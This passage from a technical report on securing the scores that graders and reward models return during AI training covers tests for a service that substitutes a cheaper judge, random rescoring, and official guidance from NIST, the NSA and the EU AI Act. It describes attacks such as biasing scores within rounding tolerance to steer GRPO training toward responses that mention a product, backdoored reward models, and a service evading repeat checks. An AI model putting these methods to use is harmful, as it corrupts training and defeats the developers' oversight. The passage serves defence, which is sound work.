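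*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test for whether a service has substituted a different model. The tester requests random numbers or strings, because each model produces them with its own patterns. The test can also estimate what share of requests went to a substitute, to within 0.04 if the tester has already studied that substitute.

### When the service returns only a number

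Most of these tests need text, so they don't work directly on a service that returns only a score. Counting how often two scores are equal adapts Gao and colleagues' comparison to such a service. Suppose the agreed judge gives a response 0.75 on 70% of runs and 1.0 on the rest, while a cheaper judge gives each score half the time. Two scores match 58% of the time if both come from the agreed judge, and 50% of the time if both come from the cheaper judge or one comes from each. The distance between the judges' score distributions is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08.

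The developer would need about 46 scores from each source for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the service used the cheaper judge for only 10% of requests, the developer would need about 4,300 from each. Scoring many different responses could make the test more sensitive, because the judges might disagree more about some of them.

A reward model is easier to test, because it should give the same response almost the same score every time. A developer with a trusted copy of the model can use it to rescore a random sample of responses. If the service substitutes another model on 10% of requests, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one false score. As with audits, the developer should choose the sample after the scores have arrived.

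"Almost the same" needs a definition because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one language model produced 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off. They propose rerunning the service's work on a trusted copy and comparing the difference between the two results with the range seen among honest set-ups.

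An attacker can still bias scores within that range. Suppose honest scores can differ by 0.02, and four equally good responses should each get 0.80. An attacker could return 0.81 for the two that mention a product and 0.79 for the others, and every score would pass the check. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is now 0.01, so the training weights become +1, +1, −1 and −1. To catch this, the developer has to check whether the small differences consistently favour one kind of response. Rounding scores to one decimal place before training would also remove this particular bias, but it would erase real differences between responses too.

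If the developer has no trusted copy of the grader, it can save a set of responses and send them to the service again each week. A sudden change in the scores would suggest a new grader version. This check can't detect that a service used the wrong grader from the start, and a service that recognised the repeated responses could return the old scores.

### Which defence covers which route

| Route | Most useful defence | What can still get through |
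|---|---|---|
| Dishonest labeller | Hidden test items and audits | Lies on topics that nobody checks |
| File altered on a hosting site | Signatures and pinned hashes | Faults already present at signing |
| Reward model backdoored by its publisher | Audits and graders trained on other data | Triggers or topics that nobody tests |
| Malicious software release | Pinned versions, build records and a waiting period | An attack that stays hidden longer than the wait |
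| Router that changes scores | Signed scores or an attested router | Blocked requests |
| Host that substitutes another grader | Attestation or random rescoring | Faults in the agreed grader |
| Malicious training platform | Tests on data that the platform never sees | Damage on untested topics |

A developer on a small budget could start with defences that need no outside cooperation. Pinning software versions, keeping hashes of downloaded files, rejecting failed requests and rescoring a random sample cost little. Signed scores and attested graders require the provider's help, so they are more realistic for a large customer that can ask for them in a contract.

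### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers much of what goes into producing a score but contains little about the score itself. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, includes poisoned data, poisoned models and attacks through suppliers. A false preference label or backdoored reward model would fit these categories, but there is no separate category for a score that someone alters on its way to the training code.

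The closest existing guidance on securing scores is the AI data security guidance that the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published in May 2025. It recommends digital signatures for datasets used in training, explicitly including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and says that whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. This would protect stored preference labels, but the recommendation does not cover the scores that a grader returns during training.

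Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must guard against manipulation of training data and of "pre-trained components used in training". A downloaded reward model would plausibly count as such a component. The article doesn't mention rewards or scores, and it applies only to high-risk systems.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
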